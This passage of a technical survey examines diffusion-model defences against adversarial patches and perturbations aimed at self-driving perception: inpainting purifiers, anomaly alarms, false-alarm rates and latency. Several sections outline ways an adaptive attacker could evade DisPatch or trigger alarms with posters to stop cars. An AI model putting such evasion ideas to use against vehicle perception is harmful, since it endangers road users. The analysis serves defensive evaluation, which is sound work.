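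## Finding adversarial patches and repainting them

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, tested DiffPure on ImageNet photographs with patches covering 5% of the picture. The patch survived at noise levels of 0.15 and 0.5, and the diffusion model lost the overall structure of the scene at 0.7 and 0.9. They used only images that the Inception-v3 classifier normally got right. With DiffPure in front of it, the classifier got 65.2% of them right without an attack, but only 10.5% under AdvP, which optimises a patch at a random position.

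A defence that replaces only the patch can leave the rest of the image unchanged. But if it misses the patch, the attack still works, and if it picks the wrong region, it alters part of the image that shows the real road.

### Blanking out or repainting

Several defences against patches don't use a diffusion model. SAC uses a network trained to mark patch pixels, completes the marked shape and removes it. Jedi looks for areas of unusually high entropy (roughly, disorder in the pixel values) and fills them in with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. PAD searches for regions that differ from their surroundings in content and texture, with help from a general-purpose segmentation model. NutNet divides the image into blocks and uses an autoencoder to reject blocks that don't look like normal image content. ObjectSeeker masks different parts of the image in turn,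 without trying to locate the patch, and combines the detector's results, which allows a proof of robustness under strict assumptions about the patch.

Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, argue that replacing the patch with black pixels destroys information the detector needs. Their method has one branch that looks for the edges of a patch and another that looks for abnormally large values deep inside a network. A third part repaints the region based on its surroundings. In tests on traffic-sign classification and detection, they report an average accuracy gain of 57% over no defence, compared with 37% for the best earlier method.

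Other evidence suggests that repainting helps less than this. When Wei and colleagues changed their own defence to blank the patch instead of repainting it, accuracy under AdvP fell only from 88.3% to 84.0%. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that black filling generally works well for detectors too. It may work less well against creating attacks. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) shows examples in which PAD correctly covered a patch with black pixels, but two detectors reported the black area as an object.

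The repainted area also may not match what the patch covered. If a patch covers the first digit of a "30" sign, the surroundings don't show whether the digit was a 3 or an 8, and either would look convincing. A patch on a pedestrian's coat is much easier to repaint, because the new coat only has to look plausible.

### DIFFender: comparing two guesses

*DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses one text-guided diffusion model both to find the patch and to repaint it. Wei and colleagues, largely the same team, later extended it. They had noticed that when a diffusion model denoises the same attacked image several times, the results differ most where the patch is. They suggest this happens because the model has learned what natural images look like, and patches fall outside what it has learned. The explanation is plausible, but they don't test it separately.

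DIFFender first noises the image to $t^*=0.5$. A full denoising run would be slow, so it computes the one-step estimate of the clean image twice, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt. Both estimates are blurred, but only the difference between them matters. DIFFender repeats this three times and averages the differences:

$$\hat M=\text{Binarize}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|x_a^i-x_b^i\big|\Big),\qquad m=3 .$$

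Here $x_a^i$ and $x_b^i$ are the estimates with and without the prompt, in the compressed space of a latent diffusion model. The mask $\hat M$ marks the places where the difference exceeds a threshold. DIFFender smooths the mask and enlarges it slightly so that it covers the edges of the patch. Stable Diffusion then repaints the masked area in a full denoising run with a second prompt, such as "clean". This run is the slow step, but DIFFender can skip it when it finds no patch.

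Wei and colleagues replaced each text prompt with 16 adjustable vectors and tuned them on eight images attacked with AdvP. The tuning rewards an accurate mask and a repainted image that matches the clean one in both its pixels and a network's internal features. Accuracy under AdvP rose from 77.9% with ordinary words to 88.3% with the tuned vectors. Under three attacks not used in the tuning, the gain was between 4 and 6 percentage points.

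The table shows Inception-v3's accuracy on the ImageNet test. LaVAN is another attack that places a patch at random, and RHDE uses ordinary-looking stickers and searches for the most harmful position for them.

| Defence | Clean | AdvP | LaVAN | RHDE stickers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 0% | 8.2% | 39.8% |
| DiffPure | 65.2% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 44.9% |
| Jedi | 92.2% | 67.6% | 20.3% | 47.7% |
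| SAC | 92.8% | 84.2% | 65.2% | 41.0% |
| DIFFender | 91.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% | 53.5% |

DIFFender did best under all three attacks, but its lead over SAC on AdvP was modest, and the stickers still caused errors in nearly half the images. A cartoon sticker looks like it belongs in a photograph, so the two guesses differ less. Larger patches also lowered DIFFender's accuracy, from 86–88% when they covered up to 5% of the image to 56.6% when they covered 15%.

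The extended study also includes a test closer to driving, detecting pedestrians in thermal images. The attacks altered a pedestrian's heat pattern, and DIFFender reduced their success rate against the YOLOv3 detector from 84.4% to 14.8% in one case and from 89.1% to 10.2% in the other. In clean images, the detector found every pedestrian without DIFFender but missed 7% with it, and 42.2% when DIFFender had not been specially adapted to thermal images. A diffusion model that has seen few images of a given kind can evidently impair detection considerably even without an attack, which is a concern for any camera whose images differ from ordinary photographs.

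### Other ways to spot the patch

*DiffPAD* shrinks the image and uses a diffusion model to restore the lost detail. It then searches for the patch with an adaptive threshold and a sliding window, and repaints it.

*Diffbias* (2026) detects patches from the errors that a diffusion model makes as it denoises, which differ between a patch and a clean image. It focuses on the denoising steps where this difference is most informative, and gives each region an "energy" score for how abnormal its path through those steps is. The score combines a kinetic and a potential term. Similarity and consistency checks then suppress false alarms from the background, and the same diffusion model repaints the region. Diffbias has more evidence to use than DIFFender because it follows several steps, while DIFFender compares two quick guesses at one noise level.

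Diffbias's evaluation covers people (INRIA), everyday scenes (COCO) and printed patches (APRICOT). Its abstract claims the best detection performance to date with no loss on clean images, but gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much the more elaborate search improves on DIFFender or DisPatch.

### DisPatch: regenerating everything

DisPatch first regenerates the whole image, then looks for the patch by checking which parts changed most. Ma and colleagues call it the first diffusion-based defence for object detection, although *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness* (2024) had already tested latent diffusion against patches on YOLOv5.

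An inpainting model needs something to work from, so it can't repaint the whole image at once. DisPatch lays a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells over the image. In one run the model repaints the white cells and uses the black ones as context, and in a parallel run it does the opposite. With $m_0$ and $m_1$ for the two masks and $\mathcal D$ for the inpainting model, the regenerated image is

$$\tilde I=\mathcal D(I;m_0)\odot m_0+\mathcal D(I;m_1)\odot m_1 .$$

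DisPatch then measures how far each pixel's colour has moved, $D_{ij}=\|I_{ij}-\tilde I_{ij}\|_2$, and smooths the result. An algorithm called k-means splits the pixels into two groups, with each pixel in the group whose average distance is closer to its own. DisPatch treats the group with the larger distances as hostile and replaces only those pixels:

$$\hat I=A\odot\tilde I+(1-A)\odot I ,$$

where $A$ is 1 on the suspicious pixels and 0 elsewhere.

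DisPatch doesn't require anyone to set a threshold or supply example patches. But k-means always returns two groups, so DisPatch repaints part of every image, even those without a patch. The design relies on the model repainting harmless regions well enough that this doesn't matter.

The cell size is a compromise. With a 16 by 16 grid, a cell could cover a whole small object, and the model sometimes removed the object. With a 64 by 64 grid, the model had too little contiguous context, and YOLOv3's mAP@0.5 under attack fell from 0.903 to 0.747. The chosen grid is fine enough for the people in the test photographs. On a camera frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, however, each cell would be 60 by 34 pixels, and a distant pedestrian 8 pixels wide and 20 tall could fit inside one. The model would have only road around that cell as context and would probably paint more road. If the pedestrian stood out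 clearly enough, DisPatch would treat the large change as a sign of an attack and keep the empty road.

DisPatch was as accurate with five denoising steps as with 50. It takes 0.32 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card, and Ma and colleagues consider this processing time a challenge for automated driving. When they replaced the diffusion model with a masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden parts of an image without repeated denoising, mAP@0.5 dropped by only about 1% in a small test with YOLOv3. Much of DisPatch's success may therefore come from the checkerboard and the comparison rather than from diffusion.

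### Results on people and printed patches

For hiding attacks, Ma and colleagues used the 288 test images of INRIA-Person, photographs that each show at least one person. They are not road scenes and don't form a sequence for a tracker. The team computed three kinds of attack separately for YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR, and put a patch on every person. AdvPatch is a conspicuous printed square, NatPatch resembles an ordinary picture such as an animal, and AdvTexture imitates patterned clothing. The table gives mAP@0.5, averaged over the three detectors. The averages for individual attacks are calculated from the published results.

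| Defence | Clean | AdvPatch | NatPatch | AdvTexture | All attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.939 | 0.555 | 0.766 | 0.739 | 0.686 |
| SAC | 0.924 | 0.620 | 0.761 | 0.722 | 0.701 |
| NutNet | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.812 |
| Jedi | 0.942 | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| PAD | 0.939 | 0.871 | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.872 |
| DisPatch | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.890 | 0.867 | 0.893 |

DisPatch's overall lead over PAD is 0.021, and nearly all of it comes from AdvPatch. PAD did slightly better on patterned clothing. It also had higher average recall (0.681 against 0.667), which is the share of people found, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how closely the box must fit. Speed is a stronger argument for DisPatch, because PAD took more than a minute per image.

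DisPatch even improved mAP@0.5 on clean images, though average recall fell slightly, from 0.718 to 0.705. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to the inpainting model and the detectors both having been trained on COCO, so regeneration may make an image more like the detector's training data. A carmaker could also train both models on the same data, but the gain shouldn't be expected from an off-the-shelf diffusion model.

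ObjectSeeker scored 0.497 under attack, well below the score with no defence. This is weak evidence about the method, because ObjectSeeker assumes a single patch per image and most of these photographs had several. When Zheng and colleagues tested it with one patch, it raised YOLOv3's average precision for people from 32% to 69%.

For creating attacks, Ma and colleagues used 873 test images from APRICOT, each with one printed patch. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported a false object with a confidence above 0.3 that overlapped the patch by at least 0.1. DisPatch reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks, in which any false object counts, from 42.4% to 24.8%, and NutNet reduced it to 25.0%. Attacks aimed at a particular class succeeded in only 8.2% of cases without a defence, and DisPatch cut this to 1.3%. A patch that still produces a phantom object in a quarter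 of the photographs would remain a serious problem for a car, particularly if one success during an approach is enough.

The team also printed an AdvPatch 12 inches square, attached it to a person and selected 600 video frames from indoor and outdoor recordings. Depending on the lighting, the attack succeeded against YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of frames without a defence and in 17% to 26% with DisPatch. Against Faster R-CNN, the rate fell from around 40% to 9% or less. The person counted as hidden if no matching box had a confidence above 0.9, a much stricter requirement than in the APRICOT test. A system with an ordinary threshold would have detected some of the "hidden" people, so the figures don't measure the share of pedestrians that a car would miss.

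### A less favourable comparison

Zheng and colleagues tested nine defences of this kind on 11 detectors, with patches from 13 attacks. They did not include DisPatch. DIFFender did poorly in detection despite its lead in ImageNet classification. Average precision for people was 30.7% without a defence and 56.2% with DIFFender, the lowest of the nine. NutNet reached 76.5% and PAD 76.1%. On YOLOv7, which resisted the patches fairly well by itself, DIFFender lowered average precision from 65.1% to 56.5%.

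Most of the defences had trouble with patches that look natural. One patch in the shape of a dog left the detectors with an average precision of 73.5%, and DIFFender lowered this further to 67.5%. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural and unnatural patches, although earlier researchers had thought that the fine detail in natural-looking patches was harder to tell apart from the surroundings. They argue that the conspicuous patches have similar statistics to one another, while the natural ones fall outside what the defences have learned to recognise. When they retrained SAC and two other patch detectors on a wider range of patches, average precision rose by about 15 percentage points. DisPatch has no training set of patches that could be widened in this way, and DIFFender has only its eight tuning images.

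Finding the patch accurately also matters less than it seems. NAPGuard, one of the retrained methods, produced by far the most accurate masks, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average. A defence may only need to break up enough of the patch to stop it working. Masks that are too large can do more harm than ones that are too small. PAD, for example, fell behind several other methods in tests with printed patches because it tended to mistake people for patches.

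### What the adaptive tests leave open

Most of these detection results come from attackers who knew the detector but not the defence. Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows DisPatch. To the original attack loss they added a term that makes the patch $\delta$ resemble its own regenerated version $\tilde\delta$:

$$L=L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\;\text{mean}\,\|\delta-\tilde\delta\|_2 .$$

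If the inpainting model reproduces the patch accurately, DisPatch detects no difference and leaves the patch in place. $\alpha$ sets the weight given to this. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP@0.5.

| Attack | Defence | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=5$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvPatch | None | 0.498 | 0.761 | 0.802 | 0.857 |
| AdvPatch | DisPatch | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.904 |
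| NatPatch | None | 0.707 | 0.765 | 0.808 | 0.826 |
| NatPatch | DisPatch | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.868 |

The extra term helped patches escape notice, but they lost most of their ability to fool the detector. The gradients of the two terms pointed in opposing directions for almost the entire optimisation. Ma and colleagues conclude that DisPatch is robust to adaptive attacks. The experiment does show that it is hard to make a patch that fools the undefended detector and also passes through regeneration unchanged.

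But an attacker doesn't need to fool the bare detector, because the detector behind DisPatch never receives the original image. It receives $\hat I$, the repainted one. Ma and colleagues describe $L_{\text{attack}}$ as the original attack loss, and nothing in their description has the detector's loss computed on the repainted output. The natural objective for a hiding attack would be

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb E_z\Big[\max_i\,c_i\big(\hat I(x_\delta,z)\big)\Big],$$

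where $x_\delta$ is the image with the patch, $z$ is the random noise in the sampling and $c_i$ is the confidence of box $i$ on the person. This objective doesn't require the patch to survive. DisPatch may replace all of it, provided that whatever it paints there still hides the person. That is conceivable because each run keeps half of the checkerboard cells, so the model repaints one half of a large patch while looking at the other half. The attacker could also try to make DisPatch repaint the person along with the patch. With only five sampling steps, computing gradients through the inpainting should be feasible, and the test leaves open how DisPatch would fare.

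An attacker could also exploit the split into two groups. Suppose that regeneration changes 90% of the pixels by 0.05 and the patch, which covers 5%, by 0.3. K-means then separates the two cleanly. Now the attacker adds a decoy of the same size elsewhere, with a pattern so unpredictable that its pixels change by 0.9. K-means now produces groups with averages of about 0.06 and 0.9, divided near 0.48, and the patch falls in the group of harmless pixels. These numbers are invented, but the weakness follows from the two-group rule. A billboard full of small print could have the same effect by accident.

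DIFFender's adaptive test comes closer to what is needed. For AdvP and LaVAN, Wei and colleagues used BPDA, which runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient backwards, so the classifier's loss does depend on the repainted image. They also passed the gradient through the thresholding step unchanged. However, the substitute function may be a poor approximation. A common choice is to assume that the defence returns its input unchanged, which is inaccurate when the defence has just painted over the patch. The attacker then learns how the old patch pixels would affect the classifier, even though those pixels no longer reach it. DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10 fell considerably when Lee and Kim computed its gradients better, and DIFFender's 88.3% could fall too.

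The adaptive test also covered only classifiers. Wei and colleagues did not adapt the RHDE stickers to DIFFender, and they describe no adaptive version of the thermal attacks on pedestrian detectors. Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on detectors and found SAC easy to bypass. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, and PAD was largely unaffected. They attribute this resistance to DIFFender's randomness and PAD's complex segmentation model, both of which make useful gradients hard to obtain. This doesn't rule out a better attack. Averaging over the randomness, as EOT does, is a standard way to deal with a defence like DIFFender.

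The Diffbias abstract mentions digital and physical attacks but no adaptive one. The results on APRICOT don't test an adaptive attack either, because its photographs date from 2020, six years before Diffbias was published, so the patches in them couldn't have been designed to evade it. An adaptive attacker would look for a patch whose path through the denoising steps seems ordinary, or for one that still hides the pedestrian after Diffbias has repainted it.

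## Using diffusion models to raise an alarm

A diffusion model can also check an image without changing it. The software computes a score for how unusual the frame looks, and the car reacts if the score passes a threshold. All other frames reach the perception model untouched, which avoids the loss of accuracy on clean images that purification causes. However, Ma and colleagues point out that an alert doesn't correct the detector's output.

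Alarms for adversarial examples are older than diffusion models. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) added a small network to a classifier and trained it to tell clean images from attacked ones. The network also recognised attacks that were similar to, or weaker than, the one it was trained on, but another attack fooled both the classifier and the alarm. A diffusion model learns only from ordinary images, so in principle an alarm built on one doesn't need examples of attacks.

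Most studies of such alarms report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not measure the share of attacks an alarm detects at a given false-positive rate. If one clean image in 100 scores higher than every attacked image and the rest score lower, the AUROC is 0.99, but an alarm with a false-positive rate below 1% would detect no attacks.

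### Distance from a reconstruction

The simplest score comes from adding noise to the image, denoising it, and measuring how far the result $R(x)$ is from the input:

$$e(x)=\|x-R(x)\| .$$

*DiffDefense* (2023) found that clean images had much smaller reconstruction errors than attacked ones after the same number of iterations. Detecting attacks by this error gave an AUROC between 0.99 and 1 for FGSM, PGD, PGD with EOT, AutoAttack and the black-box Square Attack. The diffusion model was trained on the same data as the image classifier under attack, which is probably why clean images were so easy to reconstruct. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) turns an image into noise and back with DDIM, then uses the resulting image to tell whether the original was attacked.

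Adversarial images don't always produce large reconstruction errors. DIRE, a method for recognising AI-generated images, relies on diffusion models reconstructing diffusion-generated images more accurately than real photographs. An alarm that reacts only to large errors might therefore miss the diffusion-generated traffic cones and leaf piles used to attack depth estimation.

Checking for unusually small errors may not solve this. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested DIRE against SHIFT, a diffusion-guided attack on agents that choose actions from images. A classifier trained on DIRE's errors recognised ordinary diffusion outputs but missed SHIFT's images. The paper suggests that the attack's guidance pushes the images away from what the diffusion model normally produces, which raises their errors to the level of real photographs.

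An attacker can also target the reconstruction error directly. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) used tiny perturbations to reduce several reconstruction-based detectors to near-random accuracy in white-box tests. The perturbations also transferred between detectors and between generative models, and neither adversarial training nor diffusion purification stopped them. This shows that reconstruction error is easy to manipulate, although these detectors are designed to detect AI-generated images and the attacker did not also have to fool a driving model.

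For patches, inpainting makes the comparison more local. According to Ma and colleagues, an earlier method called LDM repaints an image through several checkerboard masks, compares the results with the original and rejects the image if they differ too much. DisPatch makes a similar comparison but flags some pixels in every image, so it would need a fixed threshold to serve as an alarm.

The threshold should also apply to the average change over an area of the right size. Suppose repainting changes ordinary pixels by 0.05 and patch pixels by 0.3, and the patch covers 1% of the frame. The average over the whole frame rises only from 0.05 to 0.0525, and a leafy tree could easily cause the same rise. Taking the largest average over small windows makes the patch stand out, but each frame has hundreds of windows, and any of them could trigger a false alarm.

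### Disagreement before and after purification

A different approach is to run the perception model on both the original image and the purified one, $P(x)$, and compare the outputs:

$$D(x)=\|g(x)-g(P(x))\| .$$

For a classifier, $g$ can be the list of class probabilities. For a depth network, it is a distance in metres. For a detector, the software has to match the two sets of boxes and count the unmatched ones. The score is unaffected by oddities that don't change the output. A strange billboard may be hard to reconstruct, but it doesn't raise the score if the detector finds the same cars and pedestrians before and after reconstruction.

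The OpenPilot tests by Chen and colleagues used diffusion to repair driving images, not to raise an alarm, but they indicate how large the signal could be. With the car ahead within 20 metres, diffusion reduced Auto-PGD's average distance error from 34.45 metres to 4.98 metres. The estimates before and after diffusion therefore differed by more than 29 metres on average, which would be easy to detect. After plain Gaussian noise, however, diffusion sometimes increased the error, and at longer range it led the network to underestimate distances. Because the purifier itself causes some disagreement, the alarm threshold would have to allow for that at each distance.

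The alarm also depends on the purifier removing the attack. If a patch survives, both outputs are wrong in the same way and the alarm does not go off. In the ImageNet test by Wei and colleagues, patches survived DiffPure even at a noise level of 0.5, so an alarm against patches would need inpainting instead. An attacker who knows about the comparison would look for a change that produces the same wrong answer before and after purification.

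### Averaging the score over noise levels

A diffusion model's score function can serve as an alarm without any reconstruction. It points towards more probable images, and its length is usually smaller for clean images, which need less of a push. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, found that this length depends heavily on the noise level and that the ranges for clean and attacked images overlap. (This is not the Zhang team behind *Purify++*.)

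Their remedy is to average the vector over many noise levels:

$$S(x)=\mathbb E_{t\sim U(0,T)}\big[\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\big]\approx\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_\theta(x_t,t).$$

To compute the expected perturbation score (EPS), the method makes a noised copy of the image for each diffusion step up to $T$, passes each copy through the diffusion model once, and averages the outputs. The resulting score has as many values as the image. Zhang and colleagues used $T=20$ on CIFAR-10 and $T=50$ on ImageNet, out of 1,000 steps.

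Their theory explains why the noise should be low. If clean images followed a bell curve with variance $\sigma_x^2$, a perturbation $\delta$ would shift the average score by an amount of size

$$\mathbb E_t\left[\frac{\delta}{\gamma_t^2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_t^2}\right],$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the weight of the image and $\sigma_t$ the standard deviation of the noise. More noise generally increases the denominator and makes the shift harder to see. Real images don't follow a bell curve, but the experiments agree with the theory on this point. At step 50 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17, compared with 0.46 for DiffPure at its ImageNet setting. A purifier has to drown the attack, whereas the alarm needs to leave it visible.

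EPS-AD, the full method, compares the test image $y$ with $n$ clean images through their average scores $S_i$:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(S_i,S_j)-\frac2n\sum_i k\big(S_i,S(y)\big)+k\big(S(y),S(y)\big).$$

This quantity is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two vectors are. With a standard Gaussian kernel, the first and last terms are the same for every test image, so the alarm depends on how little $y$ resembles the clean images. In practice, part of the kernel is a neural network, which Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 clean images and 20,000 images with two types of FGSM attack at 1/255. EPS-AD therefore needs examples of attacks, though not of every attack it has to detect.

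The table gives the AUROC on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. BIM is similar to PGD but starts from the original image instead of a random point.

| Attack and budget | Length of a single score | Length of EPS | EPS-AD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.897 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| BIM, 4/255 | 0.721 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 0.915 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.535 | 0.615 | 0.964 |
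| BIM, 1/255 | 0.524 | 0.562 | 0.985 |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 0.535 | 0.611 | 0.994 |

Averaging helps a lot at 4/255. At 1/255, detecting attacks by the length of the average is barely better than guessing, and most of the improvement comes from the trained kernel. The kernel alone isn't enough, since it reached only about 0.71 when Zhang and colleagues gave it the raw images. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet also worked for attacks on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.966 to 0.999 at 2/255, so its training images may not have to match the camera's exactly. None of these tests used driving images or patches.

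Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows both the classifier and the alarm. On CIFAR-10, the attacker maximised

$$\ell\big(f(\hat x),y\big)-\alpha\,\text{MMD}^2(\hat x),$$

where the first term is the classifier's loss on the attacked image $\hat x$ and $\alpha$ sets the importance of evading the alarm. With $\alpha=0$, the attack succeeded on 96% of images and the AUROC was 1. With $\alpha=1$, the AUROC fell to 0.915, but only 4% of attacks still fooled the classifier.

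These two numbers don't show the relevant figure, which is the share of images on which the attack both fools the classifier and avoids the alarm. The AUROC also counts failed attacks. The team reported no success rates between these two extremes, although an AUROC of 0.93 at $\alpha=0.0001$ suggests that a small weight already had most of the effect on the alarm. The paper's standard attacks took only five steps, and it gives no other step count for this test. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls EPS-AD vulnerable to diffusion-based adaptive attacks, but it cites earlier attack papers for this and does not test it.

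*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* used EPS to control the purifier instead of to raise an alarm. The length of each image's EPS vector set the amount of noise added to that image. Using a single score in place of EPS worked less well. With the single score, DiffPure's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.7% to 92.8%, but its robust accuracy against an adaptive attack fell from 48.0% to 47.2%.

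### False alarms at 30 frames a second

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 1,800 frames a minute. With a false-positive rate of 1% per frame, it would raise 18 false alarms a minute, and a car with six such cameras would have 108. Limiting each camera to one false alarm in 1,000 hours would require a rate of about one in 108 million frames.

Zhang and colleagues used 500 clean images for each AUROC. Even if none of them causes a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, which is nearly 11 false alarms a minute and more than any driver would tolerate.

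The car therefore has to combine results over time, for instance by reacting only if several frames within a second exceed the threshold. The table shows how this affects a 1% false-positive rate. The last column assumes an attack on three frames within the same second, each with a 90% chance of exceeding the threshold.

| Frames needed out of 30 | False alarms per hour, frames independent | False alarms per hour, frames identical | Chance of detecting a three-frame attack |
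|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 937 | 36 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 36 | 2% |

Requiring five frames to trigger the alarm would leave one false alarm in 24 hours of driving if frames were independent, but successive frames are nearly identical. A truck with an odd mural that triggers the alarm in one frame will probably trigger it for as long as the truck is in view. In the extreme case, all frames in a second give the same result, and pooling them does not reduce false alarms at all. A developer has to measure false alarms on long stretches of real video, because how often they occur in consecutive frames can't be measured on still images.

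Pooling also works less well against brief attacks. The tracker-hijacking attack by Jia and colleagues needed only two to three frames, so a five-frame rule would almost always miss it. A patch that stays in view for several seconds is much easier to detect.

Zhou and colleagues (not the team behind CAP-Attack) designed USAD for windows of inputs from the start, without a diffusion model. USAD compares the classifier's internal features for a window with those for a reference set of clean images. It measures how widely the features are spread and how much they change when it adds a little noise to each image. To set the threshold, it repeatedly mixes the two groups, splits them at random and records how large a difference arises by chance. This limits false alarms to a chosen rate, 5% in the tests.

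On CIFAR-10 with PGD at 4/255, USAD detected practically every window of 10 attacked images. When the attacker also minimised the difference that USAD measures, it still detected 82% of windows of 10 and nearly all windows of 20. Detection was harder when only some of the images in a window were attacked. USAD detected 90% of windows of 50 when 20 of the images were attacked, and 35% when 10 were.

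A false-alarm rate of 5% per window is far too high for a car. With windows of 10 frames, it amounts to nine false alarms a minute. The guarantee also assumes that the images are independent draws from the same source as the reference set. Ten consecutive video frames show one scene, so their features are less spread out than those of ten unrelated photographs, and this could trigger a false alarm in USAD. The reference set would at least have to consist of short video clips.

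### Rain, glare and unfamiliar objects

Semantic shift and covariate shift can both raise a diffusion-based score, even when nobody has attacked the image. A semantic shift brings new content, such as a sofa on the motorway. In a covariate shift, familiar things look different, as they do in heavy rain or low sun. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) distinguishes between monitors for these two kinds of shift.

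*Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) uses this to detect unfamiliar objects. Its diffusion model processes the internal features of a segmentation network, which assigns a class to each part of the image. The method adds noise to the features, has the model estimate the direction back towards normal features, and treats an error in that estimate as a sign of something unfamiliar. Using features instead of pixels is faster and makes it harder for the model to reconstruct an unfamiliar object by extrapolation. The tests included driving images, but the targets were unfamiliar objects, not attacks.

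A warning about a sofa is also useful to a car, but the car should respond by avoiding the sofa rather than distrusting the camera. Several clues could help identify what caused a warning. Rain and fog affect most of the frame and usually all the cameras, while a patch stays on one object and moves with it. The rain sensor can often confirm rain, and the clock and the car's heading can often confirm low sun. Faint pixel perturbations are harder to classify because they can also cover the whole frame. In one test, Zhou and colleagues could use USAD's two measures to separate images with a harmless shift from attacked ones, but they warn that other harmless shifts may trigger USAD.

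Raising the threshold in bad weather would reduce false alarms, but it would also give an attacker a reason to wait for rain.

The opposite error is to miss an attack because the image looks ordinary. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports that even well-trained detectors struggle to detect attacks made by generative models. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) presents MIRAGE, an attack on networks that map lanes and road edges from camera images. MIRAGE samples its images from a diffusion model trained on real driving scenes, so that a defence finds nothing unusual to remove. The paper covers defences that clean the image, but an alarm that looks for unusual images has the same weakness.

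### What a car can do with an alarm

Zhou and colleagues suggest that an online service could slow down requests from a suspicious source, switch on a defence that needs more computation or ask a person to look. A car has to react in real time, but it could run a slow purifier only on frames that raise an alarm. Most frames would then keep their full quality, but the purifier would do nothing against attacks the alarm misses.

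Slowing down is the mildest response that affects the driving. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 42 metres to stop from 50 mph but only 15 metres from 30 mph. The lower speed also gives the cameras more time to see the object from other distances, where the attack may fail. Slowing gently for a few seconds after a false alarm does little harm on an empty road but could be a nuisance in dense traffic.

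The car could also give more weight to radar or lidar. This can help it measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, but it doesn't help it recognise the colour of a traffic light. It is also difficult in a system like Transfuser, where one network relies on both the camera and the lidar. Such a car would need a second driving mode that works without the camera.

A handover requires a driver who is ready to take over. A driver who has had several false alarms that day may well take longer to react than the 2.5 seconds that Chen, Xiao and colleagues assumed for OpenPilot. An emergency stop needs no driver, but it can cause a rear-end collision, so it is hard to justify unless the alarm persists and another sensor also indicates danger.

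The more strongly a car responds to the alarm, the more an attacker gains by triggering it. For someone who only wants to stop cars, a poster with a pattern that the diffusion model reconstructs badly could be enough, and it could affect every passing car with the same alarm. Such a poster is much easier to make than an adversarial patch, because it doesn't have to fool the detector into any particular wrong output, and the attacker doesn't need to know the detector's weights. An attacker could also trigger the alarm to make the car rely on its radar or lidar, and then attack that sensor.

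A developer can limit the damage by ignoring suspicious regions that don't affect the car's path. Comparing outputs before and after purification is better suited to this than a plain distance. The software could also limit how much and for how long an unconfirmed alarm may slow the car. Both measures also weaken the response to a real attack. If an alarm can only slow the car slightly, an attacker gains little by triggering it, but the alarm may not save a pedestrian whom the detector has missed.

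## Running time on a vehicle

Purifiers and diffusion-based alarms have to keep up with the camera, which at 30 frames a second produces a new frame every 33 milliseconds. The purifier can't use all of that time, because it usually shares a computer with the detector, the other perception networks and the planner, and a car may have eight cameras.

DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds for each image of 512 by 512 pixels on an A100, a graphics card for data centres. Eight cameras at 30 frames a second produce 240 images a second, so purifying them one at a time would require

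$$240\times0.32\approx 77$$

such cards. At 250 watts each, they would draw about 19 kilowatts, roughly what an electric car needs to drive at 100 km/h. Processing images in batches would reduce the number, but a full camera frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels has eight times as many pixels as the images in this calculation.

Adding processors wouldn't remove the delay either, since each image would still reach the detector 0.32 seconds late. At 100 km/h, a car travels 8.9 metres in that time. DiffPIR, a diffusion method for restoring images, takes 1 to 2 seconds, during which the car travels 28 to 56 metres. Braking from 100 km/h at 6 metres per second squared adds another 64 metres, so a 2-second delay would nearly double the stopping distance. A tracker can partly compensate by predicting where a known car will be, but it can't do this for a child who has just stepped into the road. *AdROD* (Wu,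 Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a deadline of 100 milliseconds for perception, in which the car travels 2.8 metres.

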